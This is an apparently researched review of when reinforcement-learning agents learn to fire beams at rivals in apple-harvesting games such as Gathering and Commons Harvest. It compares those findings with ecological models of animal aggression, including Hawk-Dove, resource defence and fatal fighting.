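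Finally, suppose the attacker also loses a fixed c apples with each attack, whatever the density. For an animal, this loss could represent injury or the energy used in a chase. When L is below m, the attacker's net gain before this loss is (pN − k) × L/2. This must now exceed c, so attacking is worthwhile only when L is above 2c/(pN − k). The upper limit falls to 2(pNm − c)/(pN + k). With c = 0.5 in the same example, attacking is worthwhile only between 0.133 and 0.229 apples per step.

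| Flow L (apples per step) | Expected gain from time alone | Apples forgone while attacking | Net gain, no fixed cost | Net gain, fixed cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
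| 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

A designer can turn these limits into regrowth times. A patch with ten apple sites produces at most ten apples per regrowth period. In the example without a fixed cost, agents should attack if apples take longer than about 35 steps to grow back. With the fixed cost, they should attack only if regrowth takes between about 44 and 75 steps. The inputs are invented, but a designer could measure m, k and p in a real environment and make this kind of prediction before training.

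### Why Gathering has no peak

The lower threshold for nectar-feeding birds exists because defence uses a fixed amount of energy each day. Gathering has no equivalent, since firing does not reduce an agent's reward and a hit causes no lasting injury. An attacker gives up only time it could have spent collecting apples. If the supply of apples halves, the attacker gains half as much from an attack but also forgoes half as much. The lower threshold therefore disappears, while the limit on how fast an agent can collect apples still produces an upper one. Only the falling half of the ecologists' dome remains, so slowing the regrowth of apples moves agents from peace to attack.

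This agrees with what Leibo and colleagues found, including the peace at very high abundance. But it also means we can't use Gathering to tell which ecological model is right. Some models predict that aggression peaks at intermediate food density, and others, such as the finder–joiner game of 2003, predict that it declines steadily as food becomes denser. Gathering lacks the fixed penalty for attacking that could produce a peak. A better test would subtract a fixed amount of reward for each attack and vary the regrowth time widely. In the example above, attacks should then be most profitable at 0.2 apples per step and unprofitable well above or below that. A fixed penalty of 0.75 apples or more should stop attacks at every density.

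The condition predicts whether an attack brings a net gain, but not how often agents will fire. When L is below m, the net gain per attack shrinks as apples become scarcer, from 0.75 apples at a flow of 0.2 to 0.15 at a flow of 0.04. Agents could still fire more often, because apples arrive one at a time and slower regrowth leaves more steps in which an agent has nothing to collect and loses nothing by firing. Part of the rise in beam use that Leibo and colleagues measured may therefore reflect idle time rather than a stronger incentive to attack. Dubois and Giraldeau's distinction between the frequency of aggression and aggressiveness applies here too.

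In practice k and p also vary from moment to moment. An agent can remove a rival directly in front of it within a few steps, but takes much longer to reach one on the far side of the map. The longer a rival stays removed, the more of these positions make an attack worthwhile. Firing should therefore increase gradually with removal time rather than start suddenly at N = k/p, which is 10 steps in the example.

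A more serious omission is that the rival in this calculation never shoots back. If it does, an agent that removes it first also protects itself, so attacking can be worthwhile at densities above the upper limit. Each agent's reason to fire then depends partly on whether the other fires, so the same environment could lead to peace in one training run and mutual attack in another, much as Vahl and colleagues found in their model of foraging animals.

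### Later versions of the game

Researchers have since rebuilt Gathering and designed related games, often to test new training methods or ways of making agents cooperate. Their results support the finding that agents learn to attack without being directly rewarded for it. They provide much less evidence about the effect of scarcity, because the experiments rarely vary only the food supply.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) carried out the closest rerun in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, using a game in which apples took 40 steps to regrow and removed agents stayed out for 20 steps. They replaced the original algorithm with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. They trained an aggressive policy by rewarding agents only for their own apples, and a peaceful one by also giving half weight to the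 other agent's reward. They then blended the two policies in different proportions and matched the blends against each other. An agent earned more by being more aggressive than its opponent, but both earned less when both became more aggressive. The prisoner's dilemma therefore reappeared with a different algorithm, though the study tested only one level of scarcity.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives payoffs for two agents in a related game called Harvest. Agents can stun each other, and apples do not grow back if the agents strip an area bare. Two peaceful agents get about 0.3 each per step, and two aggressive ones about 0.06. If only one is aggressive, it gets about 0.9 and the other gets about −0.01, which is negative because each step carries a small penalty. Greed, the gain from being aggressive towards a peaceful agent, is therefore about 0.6, while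 fear, the gain from being aggressive towards an aggressive one, is only about 0.07. According to the paper, both depend on how many apples there are and how fast they grow back, which is consistent with the original results.

This version of Harvest, however, is not strictly a social dilemma by Leibo and colleagues' definition, because 2R (0.6) is less than T + S (0.89). An agent that keeps its rival stunned collects more than two peaceful agents do together, probably because a lone harvester leaves the apples more time to recover. Aggression lowers the agents' total in Gathering, but removing a competitor can raise it when the resource can collapse.

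A small programming detail can also change the payoffs. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, used a version of Gathering in which apples grow back faster near other apples and a hit removes an agent for 25 steps. The open-source program they started from let two agents remove each other in the same step. Agents trained only to collect apples then kept removing each other and collected nothing, so Smith and colleagues disallowed simultaneous removal. In the original game, mutual aggression at least gave each agent some time alone, but agents that disappear together lose that benefit.

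Attacks also emerge in much larger groups. *MAgent* (2017), which presents a platform for training many agents, describes a food-gathering world where agents learned to rush to the food and then try to kill any agent that came close. *SEA* (2023), which tests a way for agents to share spatial information during training, used a similar world with hundreds of agents and thousands of pieces of food. Agents trained independently with an actor-critic method killed each other in the centre of the map, where the food was, while those at the edge saw no food and wandered. Agents in this world have to attack a piece of food five times before they can eat it, so they have a reason to learn to attack even without rivals. Agents that shared information during training were more inclined to cooperate from the same initial conditions, so scarcity alone does not determine how much agents attack.

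*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) provides indirect evidence about the effect of scarcity. Its agents first learned not to use their beam. They also learned to harvest the densest patches, and their total catch fell to less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. Peace kept declining later in training while the catch recovered, which is not what we would expect if scarcity simply led to attack. However, the agents were also becoming more skilled, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of food scarcity.

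The other experiment varied the number of competitors. In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained agents to survive on limited food. The trained agents did not kill each other in a group of 225, but did in a group of 630. More agents sharing the same food means less for each, so this result is in the same direction as the one from Gathering. But agents in a crowd also meet more often, which could also explain the killing. The researchers also describe a small penalty connected with attacking and a reward for killing. If killing earned a reward, these attacks were not purely instrumental aggression.

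Later work also raises doubts about using attack rate as a measure. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), each agent's preferences depend on its links to others in a network. The agents with the most links were usually among the least aggressive early in learning, but most of them later fired much more often for a time. A single measurement could have made them look either peaceful or aggressive, depending on when it was taken. This was less of a problem in the original Gathering experiment, because the differences between environments appeared early and mostly lasted.

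Accuracy also matters. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes populations of neural networks that evolved by mutation and selection, without any reward function. An attack killed every agent in a three-by-three area, and the attacker could then eat what the victims had been carrying. Agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75 per cent of their attacks succeeded. Fewer attacks can therefore mean that agents aim better, not that they are more peaceful. Agents also attacked less when attacks were weaker. We would expect this from the simple condition, since a weaker attack lowers p or raises k, although these agents also gained food directly from a kill.

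Recent test suites largely omit the original game, Gathering. It is not among the nine environments in the suite by Guo and colleagues, who measure cooperation in their Commons Harvest environments by the number of apples left on the map, not the number of shots. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) also includes an apple harvest, with a beam that neither adds nor subtracts points. The beam reaches only two squares ahead, so attacks should take longer than in Gathering because an agent has to get close before it can fire.

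Apples in the game Gathering can also be too plentiful to be worth fighting over. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write the agents' policies, describes a map with about 120 apple sites and a regrowth time of 25 steps, so up to 4.8 apples can regrow per step. Two agents that move one square at a time can collect at most 2 per step between them, so by the simple condition neither would gain anything from removing the other, however long the removal lasted.

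## Does it matter whether a resource can be guarded?

In Gathering, apples grow back after a fixed time however many the agents eat, so an attacker can win a larger share but can't ruin or protect the supply. In fisheries and pastures, though, heavy use now leaves less for later. An agent that keeps others away from such a resource may also prevent its collapse, which could be a further reason to attack.

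In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied this situation with twelve learning agents. Their experiments give good evidence that guarding affects who gets the apples and how long they last. They give much less evidence about whether agents attack more often when a resource is easier to guard, as Brown's idea of economic defendability predicts.

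### A supply that can collapse

The agents in this "commons game" were independent learners, like those in Gathering, and each received a reward of 1 per apple. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. The beam was five squares wide, and one hit removed an agent for 25 steps. Neither firing nor getting hit changed an agent's reward directly.

The main difference from Gathering is how apples grow back. At each step, the chance that an apple reappears depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its site. The chance is 10 per cent if there are five or more, 5 per cent for three or four, and 1 per cent for one or two. If there are none, the chance is zero, so a stripped patch stays bare until the next episode.

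To see how this rule affects an agent's incentives, suppose five apple sites form a plus sign, far from any others, so that each site is within two squares of the other four.

| Apples left on the patch | Chance of regrowth at each empty site, per step | Expected new apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch produces the most new apples when three are left on it. An agent alone on the patch can leave those three and eat each new apple as it appears. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in this experiment, that supply is worth about 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 10 apples now. Eating the last three apples yields only 3, so a sole owner does better to leave them. If twelve agents share the new apples equally, each share is worth only about 0.8 apples, and an agent does better to eat the last three,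 even if all the others would have left them. In this example, leaving the three apples is better for an agent than eating them only if no more than three agents share the patch.

Experiments support the general point. When Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that in a similar game called Commons Harvest, groups of two to four learners kept up good harvests in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven learners. The paper gives the same explanation, that whoever eats an apple gets all of it, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth.

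### Attack disappears and comes back

With twelve learners on a large open map, training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first naivety, and it lasted about 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. Firing brought no benefit, and they soon learned not to do it.

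Abundance is one likely reason. Another is the size of the group, which we can see by extending the simple condition for Gathering. Suppose n agents share a scarce flow of L apples per step, and the others could collect everything if one of them were absent. Removing one rival raises each remaining agent's share from L/n to L/(n − 1), a gain of L/(n(n − 1)) per step. As before, an attack takes k steps, succeeds with probability p and removes the rival for N steps. It pays if

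pN > (n − 1)k

With two agents, this is the earlier condition, pN > k. If a hit is certain and removes a rival for 25 steps, an attack is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 25 steps. With twelve agents, it has to take fewer than about 2.3 steps, because the attacker alone loses the time spent attacking but shares the gain with ten others. This limit would be looser if a wide beam hit several rivals at once, or if only two agents were close enough to compete for the same apples.

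The second phase, tragedy, began around episode 900. The agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to recover. At the worst point, they ate all the apples by about halfway through an episode and collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random.

Around episode 1,500 the harvest began to recover, starting a third phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. Agents first fought where apples were extremely scarce. There, they discovered that they could remove a rival and eat apples it would otherwise have taken. They then learned to attack at higher and higher levels of abundance. Even so, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

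The agents collected similar numbers of apples early and late in training but attacked much more in the late episodes. A forecast based only on how plentiful the apples were would not have predicted this increase. Scarcity seems to have mattered mainly because it made the benefit of attacking easy to discover. Once the agents had learned to attack, they also did so when apples were less scarce, perhaps because practice had made attacks quicker.

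The apples lasted longer as the fighting spread because each hit takes one harvester off the map for 25 steps. If the agents together land one hit every ten steps, two or three of the twelve are absent at any moment, and the rest can eat more without exhausting the supply. This can happen without any agent learning that attacks protect the apples, since each only has to learn that removing a nearby rival leaves more for itself.

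Perolat and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents without a working beam. Those agents often used up the apples before the end of an episode, and they scored much lower on sustainability, measured as the average time at which agents collected their apples. This is fairly strong evidence that removals caused the recovery, at least for this learning algorithm.

Other algorithms may never get past the tragedy phase. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the result with the original type of algorithm, though in a single run. They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more widely used method that learns only from recent experience. PPO agents remained stuck in the tragedy phase under all the training settings the researchers tried. The researchers suspect that once greedy behaviour dominates, it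 reinforces itself because the agents then learn from the experience it produces.

Agents can also preserve the apples peacefully. Caftory and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which of two episodes had the better outcome for the group, and used its predictions as the agents' reward. In one version of the method, the reward gave less credit for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others. When the researchers scored episodes on both total harvest and peace, peace increased and the harvest did not fall. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), shots in Harvest fell towards zero under all but two of the training methods, while the time until the apples ran out shortened and then lengthened. A hit in that paper's version of Harvest only moves the victim to a random starting point, so firing would not reduce the number of harvesters on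 the map, and we would not expect it to protect the apples in the same way.

### One armed agent among twelve

Attacks on the open map reduced the number of agents harvesting but did not give any agent a territory. To test whether an agent could learn to hold a territory, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam.

The armed agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and fired at agents that entered it. It collected more apples per episode than the others and generally kept a healthy supply there. The eleven unarmed agents exhausted the apples in most of the rest of the map. This fits the example of the plus-shaped patch, where leaving three apples benefits a sole owner but not an agent sharing the patch with eleven others.

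The result shows that a learner can discover territorial defence when defence is profitable, but the conditions were very favourable. Nobody could shoot back, and no second armed agent could take over the area. We can't assume the same behaviour would appear among twelve equally armed agents on open ground.

People sometimes reach a similar arrangement. Perolat and colleagues mention territories in real fisheries, as well as laboratory experiments in which players of a comparable video game divided the resource among themselves. Unlike the armed agent, which had to impose such a division, people can negotiate one.

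Later test suites include maps built on this logic, in which firing at competitors is part of the intended good outcome. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a Commons Harvest map with rooms of apples. It recommends that as many agents as possible each capture a room and fire at anyone who emerges from the corridor, because an agent that controls its own room has a reason not to overharvest it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls rooms with a single entrance "naturally defensible" and adds that agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily once they have learned to exclude others.

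### Doors, walls and unequal harvests

A doorway should make attacking more worthwhile, even when agents have equal abilities. An owner inside a room faces intruders one or two at a time, so the relevant n in the condition above is closer to two than to twelve. The owner also spends less time searching for rivals, because they come in through the doorway.

Perolat and colleagues compared maps to test the effects of walls and entrances. All twelve agents had a beam this time. Three maps had the same apples in the same places. In the first, walls enclosed four regions with one entrance each. In the second, each region had two more entrances. The third had no inner walls. A fourth map kept the single entrances but packed the apples in one region more closely, so they grew back faster there.

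The researchers used a score based on the Gini coefficient to measure how equally the agents shared the harvest. The score would be 1 if all twelve agents collected the same number of apples and about 0.08 if one agent collected everything. The harvest was more unequal on the maps where agents could exclude each other more easily. On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to keep others out took by far the largest share for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the four regions were equally rich, but never did when one region was richer. Learning first brought no such advantage on the maps with several entrances or no walls.

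These findings are about inequality, and Perolat and colleagues do not report how often agents fired on each map. A very unequal harvest could come from constant shooting at a door, or from a few early shots after which the others learned to go elsewhere. In the second case, the most easily guarded map could also be the most peaceful. Dubois and Giraldeau's 2005 model of foraging animals allows for this, because challengers may stop trying when an owner can hold its food very easily.

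*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports a direct count of attacks in a different game, with 24 agents trained among 685 berry plants of five colours. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, and berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour. A hit removes an agent for 200 steps. The agents fired at each other more when walls divided the map into quadrants connected only in the middle.

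A simple reading of defendability predicts this result, but there is another explanation. Köster and colleagues point out that walls make it harder to escape a beam and force agents to compete for the berries nearby. An agent in a quadrant may fire more because its neighbours can't get away, even if it never guards the entrance. To separate the two explanations, one would have to record where agents stood when they fired.

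More recent results also suggest that giving agents rooms they can guard is not enough to stop them from depleting the apples. Guo and colleagues trained agents on three versions of Commons Harvest. One had two single-entrance rooms, one had two entrances to each room, so that each needed two defenders, and one had no inner walls. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did about equally badly in all three, with average returns of 71, 69 and 67, and left fewer than two apples on the map on average. Agents that shared all rewards equally earned between 338 and 420.

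Several differences from the original experiment could explain why no profitable territories appeared. A hit sends the victim back to a starting point, whereas the original beam removed it from the game for 25 steps. Apples have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each step, compared with 10 per cent in the original. In the main training runs, all agents shared one network, so no agent could learn to guard a room before the others did. That would remove the source of the lasting inequality in the earlier study.

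The walls mattered once the agents cared a little about each other's harvest. When an apple that another agent collected was worth a quarter as much as an agent's own, average returns rose to 191 with single entrances and 136 with double entrances, but only to 70 on the open map. Returns were higher where agents could more easily keep others out. However, Guo and colleagues did not count shots, and walls can protect apples without anyone defending them. On the open map, a single selfish harvester badly harmed the others. With separate rooms, it took more than one selfish harvester to do that much harm, because a lone harvester that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

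Among the Zenaida doves of Barbados, aggression was highest when seed was both concentrated and predictable. A room full of apples that always grow in the same places has both properties, so if learning agents behave like the doves, they should attack more there than on an open map. The only direct count of attacks, from the walled berry game, is consistent with this prediction. The persistent advantage on the map with one rich region also fits the idea that a dense patch is worth defending.

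In the dove experiment, Goldberg and colleagues put out the same amount of seed whether they concentrated it or spread it out. But in the commons game, apples that stand closer together grow back faster, so a more clumped region also produces more food. We can't tell whether the clumping or the extra food helped the first agent keep its lead. A closer test would hold the total number of new apples constant, vary how tightly they cluster and how many entrances there are, and count attacks per encounter.

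### The most productive number of attackers

A table of four payoffs cannot describe a conflict among twelve agents. Perolat and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to compare a policy that uses the beam with one that does not. The horizontal axis shows how many other agents do not attack. One curve shows the average return of an attacker, and another shows that of a non-attacker. If the attackers' curve is higher everywhere, attacking is the dominant choice, meaning that it gives a higher average return however many of the others attack.

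After 3,000 episodes, the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent gains by changing its choice alone, was for every agent to attack. But the agents' average return was highest when seven of them did not attack.

In Gathering, the conflict was mostly a prisoner's dilemma, and the two agents together did best when neither was aggressive. In the commons game, the group did best with an intermediate number of attackers. If nobody attacks, too many agents harvest and the apples run out, but if everybody attacks, the agents lose more apples to chasing and time-outs than they save by sparing the supply. Self-interest still pushes the number of attackers above the level that is best for the group.

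Agents that do not attack can gain or lose from the attacks of others. After 500 episodes, each additional non-attacker reduced the returns of attackers and non-attackers alike, as would be expected if every removal leaves more apples for all the remaining agents. By episode 3,000, when there were more than five non-attackers, an additional one raised the attackers' returns but lowered those of the other non-attackers. Perhaps the attackers had become skilled enough to keep the extra harvester away from their own apples, so it crowded the unprotected areas.

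Like the payoff matrix for Gathering, the diagram compares finished policies and does not show whether an agent would learn the better one. The twelve learners had stopped using the beam early in training and took about a thousand more episodes to find a use for it.

### Firing to protect a resource

In the original commons game, attacks protected the apples as a by-product. In some later games, agents learn to fire the beam at others whose behaviour harms the group, so it works more like a punishment.

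*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) uses the berry game with five colours. Each agent's colour shows which berry it last planted, so others can see who contributes to the dominant colour and who only eats. The study measures how much more likely agents are to fire at a free-rider than at an agent that planted the dominant colour. Agents designed to learn norms from public punishments directed more of their own punishments at those who deviated. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) found that punishment can also help the agents that receive it. Some berries in their game were poisonous, but the harm came so late that agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. Immediate punishment from others helped them learn to avoid the poison.

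In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), Gao and Ventresca found frequent firing among agents that seemed to be protecting a shared supply. They linked agents in small networks and rewarded each for its neighbours' apples as well as its own. In their version of Harvest, an agent loses 1 unit of reward when it fires its beam and 50 when it is hit, but it stays in the game. A hit therefore doesn't disable a competitor directly, although the threat of being hit may keep competitors away from the apples.

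In almost all the five-agent networks, at least one of the agents with the most links ended up firing more than nearly all the others. These agents also tended to collect the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca conclude that these agents were punishing those that depleted the apples, to their own disadvantage, to protect the neighbours whose harvest they valued. This kind of firing is cooperative, although it looks aggressive in a count of shots.

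The exception was a star-shaped network, with one central agent linked to four outer ones. The central agent learned to punish in only two of five training runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired indiscriminately to get apples for themselves, and the group's total return was lower than in any other network.

The average firing counts for these two kinds of behaviour were almost the same. In a network shaped like a house, the two best-connected agents had counts of about 20 each. In the star, the outer agents' counts ranged from 13 to 25. Readers can't tell protection from selfish attack from these counts alone. The distinction depends on the agents' rewards and on Gao and Ventresca's interpretation of them. The measurements they list include shots and apples but not the targets of the shots, so the claim that punishment was selective needs a more direct test.

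In other studies, researchers treat firing as selfish from the start. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses a game in which agents must clean up dirt so that apples can grow, and classes firing as a form of defection. Agents trained with copies of themselves fired about 11,000 times during training and hit 3,300 times. Agents that could switch to defection, and that trained with PPO agents, fired about 60,000 times and hit 12,000 times. The second group was more than five times as aggressive measured by shots but less than four times as aggressive measured by hits, because its accuracy was 20 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the first group.

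Beam-use rate is a reasonable measure of how often agents attack, but a poor measure of hostility. In Gathering, the attack rate is close to a measure of hostility because there is only one possible target and no supply to protect. In a commons game, an experimenter would also need to record who got hit, how many apples were left nearby, and whether the shooter's own harvest rose afterwards. These records would help the experimenter tell whether an agent has learned to fire only at rivals about to eat the last apple in a patch or at everyone it sees.

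Removing the beam tests more directly how the attacks affect the group, and the effect depends on the game. In the original commons game, agents without the beam exhausted their apples sooner. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, agents without it coordinated better on a single colour, which makes the berries ripen faster for everyone.

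## How do the cost of fighting and the length of a rival's removal change the decision?

In the original apple games, firing the beam did not reduce an agent's reward, and a removed target stayed out of play for a set number of steps. Animals seldom fight under these conditions, since the attacker may get hurt and the loser may return a minute later. Biologists have studied how both possibilities affect the decision to attack, and their simplest model is the Hawk-Dove game.

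### How a risk of injury limits fighting

Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs C. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, gives the standard payoffs:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each expects half of V and half of C. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk expects p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V per meeting, and a dove expects (1 − p)V/2. When C is smaller than V, hawks do better whatever the others do, and everyone ends up fighting. When C is larger, the two payoffs are equal at

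p = V/C

Hawks earn more than doves when their share of the population is below V/C and less when it is above, so their share settles at V/C. This equilibrium can also mean that every animal attacks with probability V/C.

Suppose V is 4 and C is 10. Hawks then make up 40 per cent of the population, and 16 per cent of meetings turn into fights. Each animal earns an average of 1.2 per meeting, compared with 2 in a population of only doves. If C doubles to 20, the share of hawks halves to 20 per cent, but fights fall by three-quarters, to 4 per cent of meetings, because a fight takes two hawks. No finite cost eliminates hawks, since a lone hawk among doves wins V every time without a fight.

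### The attacker's cost and the victim's loss

The injury cost C deters attacks because the attacker may be the one injured. In Gathering, removal affects the target, so a longer removal time encourages attacks by giving the attacker more time alone with the apples.

A second difference is that a dove avoids injury by giving way, but an agent in Gathering can be shot even if it doesn't shoot. When apples are scarce, a longer removal therefore increases both an attacker's gain from shooting a peaceful rival and the peaceful rival's loss from being shot.

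Most of the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, in which attacking is better whatever the rival does. But in Hawk-Dove, when the cost of fighting (C) exceeds the value of the resource (V), the best reply to a hawk is to give way. The danger of fighting therefore restrains agents only if those that hold back are safer than those that attack, for instance because they can move out of range.

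A designer can also deter attacks directly by subtracting reward for each one. The penalty needed depends on how long the rival stays away. In the earlier example, an attack takes five steps and succeeds half the time. At a flow of 0.2 apples per step, the attacker gains 0.1 apples for each step the rival is away and forgoes 0.1 for each step of the attack. The table shows the penalty that would cancel the net gain, ignoring discounting over the five steps of the attack.

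| Removal time (steps) | Penalty needed without discounting (apples) | Penalty needed with a discount factor of 0.99 (apples) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 9.50 | 3.83 |
| 1,000 | 49.50 | 4.50 |

A penalty of one apple would stop attacks when removals last 25 steps but not when they last 50. Discounting matters more for long removals. With a discount factor of 0.99, gaining 0.1 apples per step forever is worth 10 apples now, so making a very long removal permanent adds almost nothing to its value. A penalty that deters agents with a short planning horizon could fail to deter those with a long one.

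### When an animal should risk death

In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar asked when an animal should risk death in a fight. They modelled contests that end when one animal gives up or dies. One important factor was the value of the contested resource relative to the value of the animal's future.

Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, express this as a condition. Fatal fighting can arise when

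Vₒ/V < 1 − r

where Vₒ is the value of the animal's future outside the contest, V is the value of winning, and r measures how closely the opponents are related. We can see where this comes from by considering an even fight to the death between unrelated animals, for which r is 0. An animal that gives way keeps Vₒ. An animal that fights has a one-in-two chance of getting V + Vₒ and otherwise gets nothing. It does better to fight if V is greater than Vₒ. This is the Hawk-Dove condition for universal fighting, with the rest of the animal's life as the injury cost. Relatives should be more reluctant to fight, because a loser's genes benefit from a relative's victory. For full sisters among ants, r is 0.75, so the future must be worth less than a quarter of the prize.

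The pattern across species broadly fits. Lethal fighting is uncommon because winning rarely brings enough to justify the risk (Dunn, 2015), but honeybee queens, which compete for a whole colony, fight to the death. According to Science News Explores' *Fighting ‘like an animal’ may not be what you expect*, all-out fighting to the death is the rule only in certain specialised animals. Textbook examples include wingless male fig wasps, which cannot leave the fruit they hatch in, so they have no other chance to mate.

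The ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* is a difficult case for the theory. When a colony loses its queen, it raises a few sisters as replacements, and only one survives. The later-born queens have almost no other chance to reproduce, so Vₒ is close to zero, yet they usually die without fighting the first-born, which takes over the colony. Cronin and Monnin attribute this to the risk that a fight would kill both queens and leave the colony with none. If the sisters are equally strong, the later-born one should fight only if the chance that both die is below (1 − r)/(1 + r), or one in seven. But later-born queens did not fight even when experimenters had removed one of the first-born's mandibles, which should have made the later-born much more likely to win. Cronin and Monnin suggest that these queens may never have evolved the ability to judge an opponent's strength.

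For a learning agent facing permanent removal, Vₒ is the reward it could still collect in the episode. An agent in a stripped area has little to lose, so scarcity could make it more willing to risk removal for a richer patch. But when two agents compete for the same steady flow of apples, a smaller flow lowers both V and Vₒ, and the balance between V and Vₒ may hardly change.

### A peaceful population that could evolve to fight

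These models set the value of winning in advance. That is reasonable for a single piece of food that the winner eats at once, but less so when an animal defends the food around it, because the benefit then depends on where the loser goes. Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur (2012), in *Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources*, simulated this second situation and let the animals' movements determine the value of winning.

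The simulated animals lived in a square world 200 units wide, whose opposite edges were joined. It held 50,000 food items, each worth 1 unit of energy. Eaten items reappeared elsewhere, so an animal could deplete its surroundings but not the whole world. Each generation foraged for 5,000 time units, and animals that stored more energy were more likely to reproduce. Mutations occasionally changed how aggressive the offspring were. Every simulation began with an entirely peaceful population.

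The researchers varied the energy each animal lost in a fight (0, 0.1, 1 or 10 units) and the population density (250, 1,000 or 4,000 animals per world). Food was uniform, clumped or confined to 40 small patches. Uniform and clumped food gave nearly identical results. If only one animal attacked, the other fled without a fight. If both attacked, both lost the set amount of energy and the winner was random. In the standard version, the loser ran until it was 5 units away, where the winner could no longer detect it.

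There were three decision rules. Under the first, each animal attacked with its own fixed probability, which could evolve across generations. Under the second, it attacked only rivals closer than a certain distance, which could also evolve. In both cases, the opponents decided at the same time. Under the third, a challenger first decided whether to attack, again based on distance, and the other animal then fought back or fled. The challenger could therefore avoid a conflict by not attacking.

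With a fixed probability of attack, aggression evolved only where food was patchy, and it declined as density and the cost of fighting rose. When the two animals in each meeting instead had different random labels that both could see, aggression evolved in patchy food at every cost of fighting. When the cost was high, animals with one label attacked and those with the other gave way, so real fights were rare.

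The results reversed when losers could evolve how far to run. When food was patchy, losers stayed close and aggression disappeared. When food was uniform, they ran far unless the population was dense, and aggression evolved where there had been none. A loser that leaves a patch gives up good food, so it does better to stay nearby, but then the winner still faces nearly as much competition. Where food is everywhere, a loser gives up little by going far away, and this leaves the winner a large area.

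| Decision rule | Patches, loser flees out of range | Patches, loser chooses distance | Uniform food, loser flees out of range | Uniform food, loser chooses distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability of attack, with labels | Attacks evolve | Attacks disappear | Peace | Attacks evolve at low and medium density |
| Attack within a certain distance, with labels | Animals attack all but the most distant rivals in range | Attack distance falls sharply | Animals attack all but the most distant rivals in range | Attack distance rises slightly |
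| Challenger decides first | Attacks are rare unless fights are very costly or density is low | Attacks also evolve at moderate fighting costs | Attacks are rare unless fights are very costly or density is low | No clear change |

Giving challengers a way out of conflict also changed the effect of fighting costs. When the cost was low, challengers mostly left others alone. When it was very high, they attacked nearby rivals, because the cost usually made those rivals back down. A designer who imposes a cost on every agent in a fight could get fewer fights but more attacks. Imposing it only on the agent that attacks first would avoid this problem.

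Hinsch and colleagues do not claim to know which version is correct, but they find it plausible that one animal starts a conflict and takes distance into account. Gathering is closer to the second rule in that both agents act at every step and neither can avoid a conflict just by not firing. But an agent hit by the beam cannot choose how far to flee.

### How long the winner keeps control

Flight distance matters in the simulation because it determines how soon the loser can compete again. Grafen makes a similar argument about territories. If territories change hands often, a winner soon loses what it has won and a loser may do well later, so winning is worth less and an animal loses more by dying. Winning is worth much more when territories last and vacancies are rare, and a loser then has poor prospects even if it survives. V and C therefore depend partly on how the rest of the population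 behaves. For speckled wood butterflies, which contest patches of sunlight on the forest floor, the value of winning is also limited because a patch may disappear within two hours.

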